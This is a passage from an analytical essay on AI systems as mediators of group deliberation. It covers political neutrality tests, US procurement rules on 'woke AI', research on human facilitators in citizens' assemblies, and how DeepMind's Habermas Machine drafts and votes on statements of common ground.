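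Reflective neutrality shows most clearly how mediating a group differs from a private chat. The paper takes the idea from therapists, who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. A chatbot that adopts each user's slant at least treats all its users alike, but a mediator that did this would leave supporters and opponents with different accounts of the same meeting. A mediator can still usefully repeat a person's point, as a therapist would, and ask whether it has understood, as long as it gives everyone else the same version.

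Uniform neutrality allows a mediator to pay extra attention to a silent member. For example, the rule "invite anyone who has not spoken for ten minutes" applies to every member, even though it leads to unequal attention.

Relying on a diversity of models assumes that people can choose between them, but people at a meeting can rarely choose another mediator. Organisers could offer some of that diversity by having two different models summarise the same discussion and showing participants where the summaries differ. This would miss any slant that both models share, and according to the paper, most models of its time leaned liberal.

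Pettit's ideal of non-domination favours openness about bias because it helps participants to object. But the paper cites evidence that a biased model can influence people's political decisions even when they know about the bias, so a notice at the start of the meeting does not make a slanted summary harmless.

### False balance

Reasonable pluralism can mislead people even when the mediator states each view accurately. If the mediator gives equal treatment to claims with unequal support, people may conclude that the evidence is evenly divided. The paper calls this false balance "both-sidesism".

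Suppose the mediator briefs the residents by describing one street that gained trade after traffic calming and one that lost it. Even if both descriptions are true, a resident who took the two streets as typical would be too pessimistic, because the Danish review found about twice as many clear gains as clear losses. Adding the claim that takings halved as one more perspective would make the briefing worse, because it would present an unsupported figure as equal to the findings. A proportionate briefing would give the overall numbers and the size of the largest known fall.

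The remedy applies only to questions of fact. When people disagree about whether cleaner air is worth some lost business, the mediator should still present each answer with equal care.

Models can also give balanced answers to questions that their developers might prefer them to answer directly. The same paper tested several models on 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its researchers wanted direct answers to all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. GPT-4o answered directly in 64.6%. These models date from 2024, and the researchers themselves decided which behaviour was desirable, so the result mainly shows how differently two models can apply balance.

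To avoid false balance, a mediator must judge how strong the evidence is, which a strictly neutral mediator would not do. A mediator can judge the evidence without telling speakers they are wrong, so whether it should also correct false claims is a separate question.

### Impartial about content, but not about conduct

Professional facilitators have faced this problem for longer than software developers, and some of them have stopped calling themselves neutral. In Walker-Dawson's *Q&A*, an interview published by Involve, a British organisation that runs citizens' assemblies, the facilitator Dom Ward says he is impartial but not necessarily neutral. Impartiality concerns the content, so if a group is choosing between two solutions for its area, Ward should not favour either. But he intervenes when people's behaviour harms others, and he counts failing to listen as harmful. Involve's training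 materials extend such intervention to imbalances of power.

Ward thinks that a facilitator should be more impartial than a chair or a teacher, who have some ownership of the content. He also calls it a myth that facilitators have no views of their own. The skill lies in putting those views aside, and small signals can reveal them. He had to learn, for example, that people may take a nod as agreement. A language model can send a similar signal by replying "That's an excellent point" to one resident and "Thank you" to the next.

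When a remark causes harm, Ward first reminds people of the group's agreed guidelines, sometimes just by looking around the room, and intervenes more directly if the problem is serious. He finds careless language hardest to handle, such as a stereotype the speaker has not noticed. He wants to look after everyone without acting as a saviour or assuming that somebody feels hurt when they do not. An AI mediator that reads only a transcript has less information than he does because it cannot see anyone's face.

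This distinction helps a mediator more than a general instruction to be neutral, because the mediator can stop an interruption without taking a side on the closure. It works less well when conduct is part of the dispute. If an opponent of the closure says that cyclists ignore red lights, a cyclist may hear a stereotype, while the speaker thinks they have raised a safety concern. If the mediator steps in, it has partly judged the content. Some human moderators have gone further and openly taken sides. A mediator can limit the problem by asking the group to agree on rules of conduct beforehand and by naming each rule it applies.

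### How developers test for even-handedness

AI companies define political neutrality through tests of their chatbots. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model grades each answer for five faults:

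- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to engage without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal questions made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, partly because people seldom ask politically slanted questions.

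Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests even-handedness with pairs of requests, such as one for help arguing for a Democratic healthcare policy and one for help arguing for a Republican one. An AI grader compares the two responses. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Across 1,350 pairs, the scores were as follows.

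| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to mean much. The grader was a Claude model, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Some of the models' disagreements reflected different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

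Newer models have since replaced all of these. Anthropic still includes a section on political even-handedness in a 2026 model report, but a different kind of test that year produced much less favorable results. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a Washington Post analysis of answers on about 29 sensitive issues. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time, both sides 47% of the time, and never only a right-leaning view. These results are consistent with Anthropic's earlier ones, because a model can help both sides equally well when they ask and still lean one way when nobody specifies a side.

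A third approach is to ask the public whether a model seems neutral. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Trust matters in mediation because the losing side has to accept that the process was fair. But people may also trust a bland or falsely balanced answer, so perceived neutrality cannot be the only test.

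All these definitions limit when balance applies. OpenAI expects balanced coverage where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* limits its list to "reasonable" views. These conditions sensibly protect against false balance, but they move much of the political judgement into deciding what is legitimate, settled or reasonable.

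The tests leave out most of what happens in a group. Anthropic's test covers one response to one short prompt, and both companies concentrate on American politics. A mediator's influence builds up over an evening as it chooses whom to call on, which remark to follow up and what to put first in the recap. OpenAI allows a model to mirror the user's tone, but a mediator has twelve users with different tones. A question about a street closure may also have no obvious left and right versions for a grader to compare.

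A chatbot's score also does not carry over to a mediator built from the same model. Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions from its own app, but outside developers can write their own, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results. Some habits Anthropic trains into Claude may even be unhelpful in a mediator. One trait listed in its post is a belief that it is not Claude's place to push people to challenge their perspectives. That restraint is reasonable in a private chat, but a facilitator often has to ask people to take an opposing argument seriously.

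A better test for mediators would extend the paired method to whole discussions. Researchers could take the transcript of the town-centre meeting, swap the two sides so that seven residents oppose the closure and four support it, and run the mediator on both versions. They could then compare how often it asks each side for sources, how many follow-up questions each side gets, and how strongly it words their arguments in the recap. The comparison would also show whether the mediator favours majorities, which tests on single users cannot detect. It would still miss some of the mediator's influence, since facilitators who are meant to be neutral can steer a group in ways that researchers did not think to measure.

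In its post, Anthropic says it wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. This standard suits groups even better than chats, because people at a meeting can check the descriptions themselves.

### Truth-seeking and neutrality in American rules

Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI". On July 23, 2025, President Trump had signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars models from manipulating their responses in favour of ideological dogmas, and bars developers from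 intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the end user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

The order thus defines neutrality partly by intention. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) puts more emphasis on behaviour. Under its contract clause, a system's default responses must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint, and contractors should test this with paired prompts where feasible. A developer with no political motive could therefore satisfy the order's standard on intention and still fail the department's test.

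The order's own wording is not even-handed. It refers to "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion policies), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), so its only example of a dogma is one that the administration opposes. Vought (2025), the White House budget director, omits the example when restating the principle for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*.

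The two principles are compatible on most questions, but they can conflict when the evidence clearly favours a claim that one party makes and another rejects. Truth-seeking then requires the model to report the evidence, but the Energy Department's clause, read literally, forbids the model to disadvantage any viewpoint. In his guidance, Vought does not say which principle should prevail, though he suggests that truth-seeking will probably matter more for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A tool that summarises public comments on a disputed regulation needs to follow both principles.

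The order is still in force, but agencies apply it unevenly. Vought's guidance gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, drafted a standard contract clause that became stricter about unbiased AI between March and June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, but was loosened in the final version. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) explains that the final clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model factual and objective. Wiley, a law firm, gives the effective date as October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow, in *GSA Releases Final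 Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Harper reports that the Pentagon told its buyers on October 20 that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory.

The GSA also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says she does not know exactly what the phrase means and worries that officials could use it to reject content they choose to call ideological. Her objection applies to any neutrality rule whose key term only one party may interpret.

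These rules would cover a federal agency that buys a language model to summarise public comments, but not a town council or a charity. Even where they apply, they suit mediators poorly, because they allow a partisan judgement that the end user has prompted or can readily see. When an agency uses a model to summarise thousands of comments, the end user may be the official who typed the instructions. That official could ask for a summary that plays down objections, and the people who objected might never see the request.

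## What do citizens' assemblies show about human facilitators?

Human organisers have always been able to play down objections, as an official might now do with an AI summary. People have run citizens' assemblies, juries and budget meetings for decades, and researchers have measured some of the organisers' influence. These findings are the best guide to what an AI mediator might do in the same position.

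### Following from the front

Moore's title, "following from the front", describes the facilitator's dilemma. Somebody has to lead the group, or it may drift, run out of time or be dominated by its loudest member. But the group's own reasoning should determine its conclusion, so the facilitator must lead people towards one they have not yet reached.

The dilemma arises at every stage of the town-centre meeting. Someone has to frame the question, and "Should we close the centre to cars?" leads to a different discussion from "How could the centre work better for everyone?" Someone chooses the experts, such as a retail economist or a specialist in disabled access. During the discussion, the facilitator may have to interrupt a trader who has talked for six minutes and is just getting to the best point. Someone must also decide when to end the meeting. If two residents are close to changing their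 minds at nine o'clock, a vote then may have a different result from one at half past.

Some sociologists of science conclude that facilitators are the old expert elite in a new role, as "discourse-managers". Moore thinks this goes too far, but finds it useful because it shows how hard deliberation is to organise. The criticism also needs to be weighed against discussion without a facilitator, which is not free of power either. Zubizarreta and Escobar (2024) argue in *Opening the black box* that without a facilitator, the inequalities people bring into the room go unchallenged. They want facilitators' work to be more visible, so that others can support and scrutinise it.

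A small experiment in the German city of Magdeburg shows what can happen without a facilitator. Von Schneidemesser, Oppold and Stasiak (2023), in *Diversity in Facilitation*, gave five residents a briefing, a map, some forms and three hours to suggest how to make the city centre more attractive to pedestrians. One man proposed a way of working. Nobody contested it, although some frowned or leaned away. He spoke for 31.4% of the time, more than anyone else. The group made a woman its scribe after he remarked that women mostly have better handwriting. The residents did give reasons and respond to each other, but they left many topics unfinished and stopped after an hour and three-quarters.

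### An experiment with partisan moderators

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested how far a facilitator can move a group by taking sides. Their subjects were 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale in 2007, who did not know they were in an experiment. The students voted on their own coursework, and the results bound the whole class. They chose first between three short papers (option A) and one short paper plus a long one (option B), then between a single final exam on the whole course (A) and a midterm plus a final (B).

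They discussed each question for 15 minutes, in 24 groups of about five, and then voted by secret ballot. A graduate student moderated each group. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned the moderator a neutral script, one that favoured A or one that favoured B. Partisan moderators made three short statements, at the beginning, middle and end, and could nod or shake their heads while students spoke. Moderators using one script for the long paper, for example, pointed out that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of the assignment, and that students could reuse the ideas from their short paper.

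| Vote | Moderator | Students | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Neutral | 41 | 83% | 17% |
| Writing | Backed A | 34 | 97% | 3% |
| Writing | Backed B | 32 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Exam | Neutral | 49 | 6% | 94% |
| Exam | Backed A | 27 | 18.5% | 74% |
| Exam | Backed B | 31 | 0% | 97% |

In the writing vote, a moderator who backed A raised its support by 14 percentage points, and one who backed B raised B's by 20.5. The larger figure does not show that the push for B was stronger, because 83% of the neutral groups already chose A and a moderator could add at most 17 points. The exam vote had a similar ceiling effect, since nearly everyone preferred B. Backing B had no detectable effect there, but backing A cut B's support by almost 20 points.

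The estimates are imprecise. In the writing vote, the plausible effects range from just above zero to 28 points for backing A and 41 points for backing B. The effect of backing A was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for students' earlier preferences, while the effect of backing B remained significant in every analysis. The analysis may also understate the uncertainty, because it treats the 107 votes as independent even though students in the same group heard the same script and could influence one another. The exam vote is weaker evidence still, because the first discussion may have affected the second.

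The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the moderator's endorsement from that of the argument that came with it. Students may have switched because they were persuaded by the point about reusing ideas, though the moderator had given them only one side's reasons, or because they deferred to the person in charge, who was nodding. A mediator could avoid such deference by never revealing a preference, but it would still have the problem of one-sidedness whenever it chose which arguments to mention.

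Yale undergraduates may be easier to persuade than other people, or may treat graduate students as experts. But Spada and Vreeland suspect that their result understates moderators' influence elsewhere, because their students understood the issue and cared about it, the moderators had no power over grades, and some moderators complained that the script left them paralysed. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help to decide the city's budget, one of the researchers later saw moderators interrupt and shout. Some warned that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects. I find the argument convincing for moderators who want a particular result, but it applies less to a trained facilitator who is trying to be fair.

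In some groups, the moderator limited the length of each turn and let no one speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the writing vote, these rules raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, regardless of which script the moderator read. They had no clear effect in the exam vote, perhaps because so few students held the minority view. A mediator may therefore change the outcome by how it allocates turns, even if it never mentions the substance of the dispute.

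### Moderators with views of their own

The Yale moderators read out opinions that researchers had given them. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) studied moderators who had their own opinions, in a national deliberation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off central Africa. The organisers picked moderators at random from civil society leaders and public officials, and randomly assigned some of them to more than one group. If moderators made no difference, two groups with the same moderator should have been no more alike than any other two.

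Spada and Vreeland report that differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes, and that opinions moved towards the moderators' preferences. That share includes the effects of every difference between moderators, such as their warmth, their patience and the order in which they raised topics, so deliberate persuasion may explain only part of it. The researchers also recorded the moderators' preferences a week after the event, when the groups might already have influenced them. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, because the moderators would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

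In Tanzania, by contrast, researchers found no evidence that facilitators had contaminated the results. After the country discovered major reserves of natural gas, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues invited a nationally representative sample of voters to deliberate on how to use the revenue. Participants became more supportive of independent oversight and of limits on government borrowing. The event was a deliberative poll and Fishkin was one of the researchers, so he had a stake in its success. But the design may explain the difference, because nationally recognised experts supplied the information, which left the small-group facilitators with less reason to talk about gas.

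A facilitator with no opinion on the issue may still have a preference about how the discussion should go. Spada and Vreeland note that in earlier research, laboratory groups tended to become more extreme as they talked, but groups in deliberative polls did not. The laboratory groups had no moderators. Professional moderators often have training in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy the day, so they may discourage polarisation without meaning to. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference. If it does, moderators are partly responsible for the lack of polarisation that people attribute to deliberation, and an AI mediator trained on their example would probably learn the same preference.

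### Who gets heard

Young and Sanders were right to worry about unequal voice. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker measured this in 94 groups of five for *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012). Each group had to agree on a principle for redistributing the money its members would earn in a later task. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each group, from none to five, and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. They recorded each person on a separate audio track. An equal share of the conversation would have been 20% per person.

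| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, women reached equality in speaking time only when they outnumbered men four to one. Under unanimity, the gap was small when women were few and large when they were many. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that when every vote is necessary, the group has to listen to everyone, so a lone woman speaks more than she would under majority rule. A lone man also speaks more, which widens the gap because he already spoke his full share under majority rule.

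Talking more won members more votes as the most influential person in their group, and under majority rule no woman who was the only one in her group came first. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, found that part of the reason was interruptions, which a mediator that measured only speaking time would miss. Where women were few and the majority ruled, negative interruptions outnumbered positive ones when women spoke, and both they and others then saw them as less influential.

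All the participants were white and non-Hispanic and came from two places in the United States, and the topic was redistribution, so the pattern may differ for other people or subjects. Most importantly for facilitators, nobody actively moderated these groups, so the experiment shows the problem a facilitator would face but not how much a good one would help.

The evidence on what facilitators achieve is mixed. Research reviewed by von Schneidemesser and colleagues suggests that good facilitation can reduce exclusion in online discussions, and that a trained facilitator who upholds rules can make like-minded groups less prone to polarise. But in their own experiment in Magdeburg, talking time was distributed similarly in groups with and without a facilitator. In all three groups, the two people who spoke least were women. The experiment had only 17 participants, so it proves little, and facilitators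 may not have been trying to equalise talking time. Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often care more about airing a range of views than about giving disadvantaged people equal time, and tend not to think about gender.

An AI mediator could easily track speaking time and interruptions. But whoever sets up the meeting should consider the decision rule before relying on the mediator, since changing the rule is easy and had a clear effect. The right rule depends on the mix of men and women in the group. Unanimity would protect a lone woman among four men, but in a group of four women and one man it would tend to help the man.

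### Styles of facilitation for different goals

The other two Magdeburg groups had professional facilitators with very different methods. In the "multi-method" group of seven, the facilitator alternated between individual tasks, pairs, small groups and the whole room. She put everyone on first-name terms and had participants telephone acquaintances who might see the question differently. She also gave them profiles of people who were absent, such as a delivery driver and a young woman who used a wheelchair.

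The other group had five members and used "dynamic facilitation". They sat in a row facing the facilitator and spoke to her one at a time, for as long as they liked. She wrote what she heard on four charts, for solutions, concerns, information and questions, and sometimes checked that she had worded a point correctly. When someone raised a concern, she often asked whether they had a solution. During long contributions, the researchers saw the other members shift in their seats and twiddle their thumbs.

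Afterwards, participants answered a survey with scores of up to 5.

| Average score | No facilitator | Multi-method | Dynamic facilitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would work with others to shape the city | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| How different the perspectives were | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Easy to bring in own ideas | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The multi-method group was the most willing to work together, while the dynamic group perceived far more disagreement. These differences are consistent with the methods used, but the groups were so small that one unusual member could have produced some of them, and the dynamic group may actually have held more varied opinions. Von Schneidemesser and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits every purpose. They recommend dynamic facilitation for bringing out the range of views and something like the multi-method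 approach for building cohesion.

This complicates the facilitative aim, because "improve the discussion" can mean different things. Training a mediator on participants' satisfaction would not help a developer choose between these two methods, which scored almost the same. Rewarding ease of contribution would favour the group with no facilitator, where one man did nearly a third of the talking. The organisers have to decide first whether they want people to see their differences or to act together. For the town-centre meeting, I would start with something closer to dynamic facilitation, because the disabled resident's question and the traders' fear both need a full hearing before anyone looks for a plan.

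### Ireland and France

Citizens' assemblies handle more evidence than a three-hour workshop, so they usually have different people inform members and run discussions. Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss brought together 99 members for an opening day, five full weekends and an optional field trip between May 2022 and January 2023. Specialists presented evidence, facilitators supported the table discussions, and a chair was responsible for the whole assembly. This separation lets a member who doubts an ecologist's claim say so at a table where the ecologist does not control who speaks next.

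The chair's role is less clear-cut than a table facilitator's. In *Reflections from the Chair*, Ní Shúilleabháin (2026) describes her role as both member and overseer. The chair contributes to the assembly's work and afterwards represents its recommendations to politicians. Earlier Irish chairs were mostly judges or senior public servants, but Ireland has more recently chosen well-known people, partly to give the public confidence in the process. Ní Shúilleabháin was a science communicator, broadcaster and educator. Because chairs will have to defend the recommendations in public, they have a reason to want them to be defensible that table facilitators do not have.

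The Irish government also kept some influence at the start, because it set the topic and the Taoiseach (prime minister) nominated the chair. Parliament then stayed out of decisions, while seconded civil servants handled the administration and the organisers live-streamed and recorded the sessions. In 2024 the government supported all but ten of the recommendations. That is a good result for the members, but it does not show how much the chair or the experts shaped the recommendations.

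France mixed the roles more in its Citizens' Convention on Climate, which met from October 2019 to June 2020. The government asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. A governance committee planned the sessions and professional facilitators ran them. Experts also helped the citizens develop their measures, and lawyers helped put these into legal language.

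This assistance made the proposals easier to use, since few people know how to draft a law, but it also caused a dispute about whose proposals they were. An expert who says a measure would not work is informing the group. If the same expert then suggests one that would, the group may adopt it mainly because it has no other workable text. Researchers who observed the sessions, including the economist Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet, judged that the organisers and experts had contributed significantly but left the citizens free to choose. However, people can choose freely from a list while somebody else controls what is on it, and Pettit counts that control of the agenda as a form of power.

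The choice of who leads an assembly can raise the same concern. In France, according to Ní Shúilleabháin, the leadership of the Economic, Social and Environmental Council picks the chair. The council is a consultative body one step removed from the government, whereas in Ireland the prime minister picks the chair. Assembly members don't choose their chair in either country.

### Pressure from those who pay

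Many facilitators work for firms or charities hired by a public authority, so they are expected to be impartial while depending on a client that may favour a particular outcome. In interviews in 2021 and 2022, 25 professionals who design or run mini-publics described working in this position. One said that after she had spent six days with a citizens' jury, the authority that commissioned it feared the jurors would say no and pressed her to get them to a "maybe". She refused, replying, "It's not my job to engineer you an outcome."

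Authorities most often tried to interfere in the choice of expert witnesses and the briefing material, and sometimes in the final report. One threatened to withhold payment until the contractors made changes. Others wanted participants or practitioners to sign non-disclosure agreements, which the professionals regarded as a warning sign. A commissioner can also exert control less openly, by setting a remit so narrow that a group discussing climate change never questions economic growth, or by allowing so little time that facilitators must "park" awkward subjects and never return to them.

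These professionals mostly said they had resisted. They negotiated for better conditions, threatened to leave or, in one case, walked out of a contract. But they relied more on experience and reputation than on formal rules, so a newcomer who needs the work has less to bargain with. The interviewers found many of them through their own contacts, and facilitators who had given in may have been less willing to talk about it. Several also rejected neutrality as an ideal. One said, "I am not neutral about power in the room". Facilitators described using their position to support marginalised participants and to raise questions about inequality that the commissioner had left out.

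The facilitator's discretion can therefore protect participants from the client, but it can also let the facilitator's own politics influence the discussion. An AI mediator would obey the client more reliably. If an authority adds "guide the group towards a conditional yes" to its instructions, the system may comply, and no colleague will threaten to resign. Its developer could train it to refuse such requests, but would then be making a political judgement on behalf of every group that uses it. Some of the professionals trust the participants more, who soon notice when somebody tries to steer them and often defend the process better than its organisers do, though they can do this only if they can see the steering.

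### One system in both roles

Experience with human assemblies suggests keeping the roles of facilitator and expert separate, although an AI mediator can both allocate turns and answer factual questions. Spada and Vreeland cite a laboratory experiment by Park in which moderators had more influence when participants thought the moderators had more expertise. An AI mediator that seems very knowledgeable and also decides who speaks next would have both sources of influence.

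Suppose an AI system that serves as both facilitator and expert tells the twelve residents that no study shows takings falling by half, and the opponent who made that claim wants to object. If the expert were a separate person, a human facilitator could invite the objection and lose nothing if the expert was wrong. The combined system would have to invite criticism of its own answer, decide how much time the criticism deserves and record it fairly in the summary. It might do all this well, but if it didn't, the residents would have no one else to turn to.

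The simplest remedy is to separate the tasks. One system would run the discussion without supplying facts, and another would answer only when the group asked, using material that people with opposing views had checked. The facilitating system would treat those answers like any other contribution and ask whether anyone wanted to challenge them. However, a facilitator without knowledge of the subject may miss that the group is relying on a doubtful figure. It could still ask at a fixed point in every meeting which claims the group wants to check. The separation would also be less effective if both systems ran on the same model, since they would probably miss the same errors.

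If the same AI model facilitates every table in an assembly, even a slight lean will push them all in the same direction. Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random, as São Tomé and Príncipe did, partly because their biases may then offset one another. Among 13 human facilitators in an assembly of 100, some may lean towards the closure and others against it. Comparing tables run by the same model would not reveal its lean, because their agreement would look like the considered judgement of the whole assembly. Organisers could use different models at different tables, or keep human facilitators at some of them, and check whether the conclusions differ.

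## What happens when an AI writes a group's statement of common ground?

A system that drafts the statement for every group has more influence than any one facilitator, because its wording becomes the group's own. The best-studied example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Group members deal with the machine rather than with each other.

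### From five opinions to one text

Suppose five of the town's residents use the machine to answer the question "Should we close the centre to cars?" The procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each resident writes a short paragraph that gives a position and the reasons for it.
2. A generative model, which is a language model trained to write group statements, reads all five paragraphs and produces 16 candidates.
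3. A second language model, the reward model, reads one resident's paragraph at a time and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the five predicted rankings with a voting rule, the Schulze method, and keeps only the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four finalists.
5. The residents rank the finalists themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each resident writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the residents rank these too.
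7. Each resident chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

Voting happens at two levels, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. The machine first runs simulated elections among 64 drafts, and the residents then vote on the four that remain. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also stresses that the machine infers people's preferences in the simulated stage instead of asking for them. The residents make the final choice in each round, but only among drafts that the reward model predicted they would like, and they never see the other 60.

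When the DeepMind team tested the system without some of its parts, they found that the simulated elections contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The fairness of these elections depends on how well the reward model predicts each person's ranking. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Their small and already dated reward model, trained on people's real rankings, predicted better than a large state-of-the-art model without such training, so a more capable model would not necessarily be more accurate.

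### What the machine learns to aim at

DeepMind trained the reward model on participants' rankings and the generative model on statements that participants had rated highly, so the alignment target is approval. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had made this target explicit for an earlier system in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, where they trained a model to write the statement with the highest expected approval in a group.

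Approval does not exactly match any of the three aims. It is closest to neutrality between persons, because each member gets one predicted vote and nobody trained the system to favour a position. It serves the facilitative aim only if people approve of a text because it helped them understand one another, but they may approve of a paragraph just because it is clear and agreeable. It does not help with truth-tracking when the whole group shares a mistake, because members will probably prefer a statement that repeats the mistake to one that corrects it.

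In the predecessor study, 3,211 participants worked in groups of four or five and rated statements from 1 to 7. They preferred the trained model's statements to those of ordinary prompted language models more than 70% of the time. Members started on different sides of the question in about half the rounds, and in 40.8% of those rounds the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

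To test whether the model had simply learned to write things most British people like, Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of some drafts. The people left out agreed with the resulting statements less than the others did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on whose opinions went into them.

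In one of the study's examples, which the team picked at random from statements on divisive questions, three people gave their opinions on whether to lower speed limits. One accepted the higher limits but wanted to reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. Another wanted lower limits because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. According to the model's statement, the current limits were appropriate, enforcement near schools should be stricter, and there should be more education about how driving fast affects fuel efficiency and pollution.

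Two of the three had asked for at least some lower limits, but the statement proposes none. Nobody had mentioned education. The second person's reasons are still there, but they now support a different proposal. A newer model might write a more faithful statement, but if all three people had approved of this one, training for approval would still have rewarded it.

### The counting rule is a choice of values

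Once the machine has predicted what each member thinks of each draft, it needs a rule for turning five opinions into one choice. Suppose the drafts for the five residents come down to three:

- **A:** "We support closing the centre to cars all year."
- **B:** "We support closing the centre at weekends, with access for disabled drivers and a morning slot for deliveries."
- **C:** "We want to keep the centre open to cars and widen the pavements."

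The residents would score them from 1 to 7 as follows.

| Statement | Residents 1, 2 and 3 | Residents 4 and 5 | Total | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 each | 1 each | 23 | 3.2 | 1 |
| B | 6 each | 5 each | 28 | 5.6 | 5 |
| C | 2 each | 7 each | 20 | 3.3 | 2 |

The Schulze method uses only the order in which each person ranks the statements. It compares the statements in pairs, and one that beats every other wins. (If the majorities run in a circle, as they did for the three blocs of residents earlier, it compares the strength of the chains of victories linking the options.) Here the same three residents prefer A to both B and C, so A wins each contest by three votes to two. A then becomes the group's statement of common ground, although two of the five members give it the lowest possible score.

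B has both the highest total and the highest minimum. Ranking by total and ranking by minimum are the two ends of a family of rules that Bakker and colleagues used in the predecessor. One adjustable number, α, sets how averse the rule is to inequality. The formula raises each person's score to the power 1 − α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/(1 − α). When α is 0, this gives the ordinary average, which ranks the statements in the same order as the total. When α is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean. Low scores matter more as α grows, and at infinity only the least satisfied member counts. B wins at all three values, but A, the majority's choice, comes last when α is 1 or infinite.

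Choosing a rule therefore means taking a view about what a group owes its members. Majority rule gives the larger side its favourite even when its members would barely mind the alternative. Choosing the highest total lets a large enough gain for some people outweigh a loss for others. Choosing the highest minimum protects the least satisfied resident, who may be vulnerable or just stubborn.

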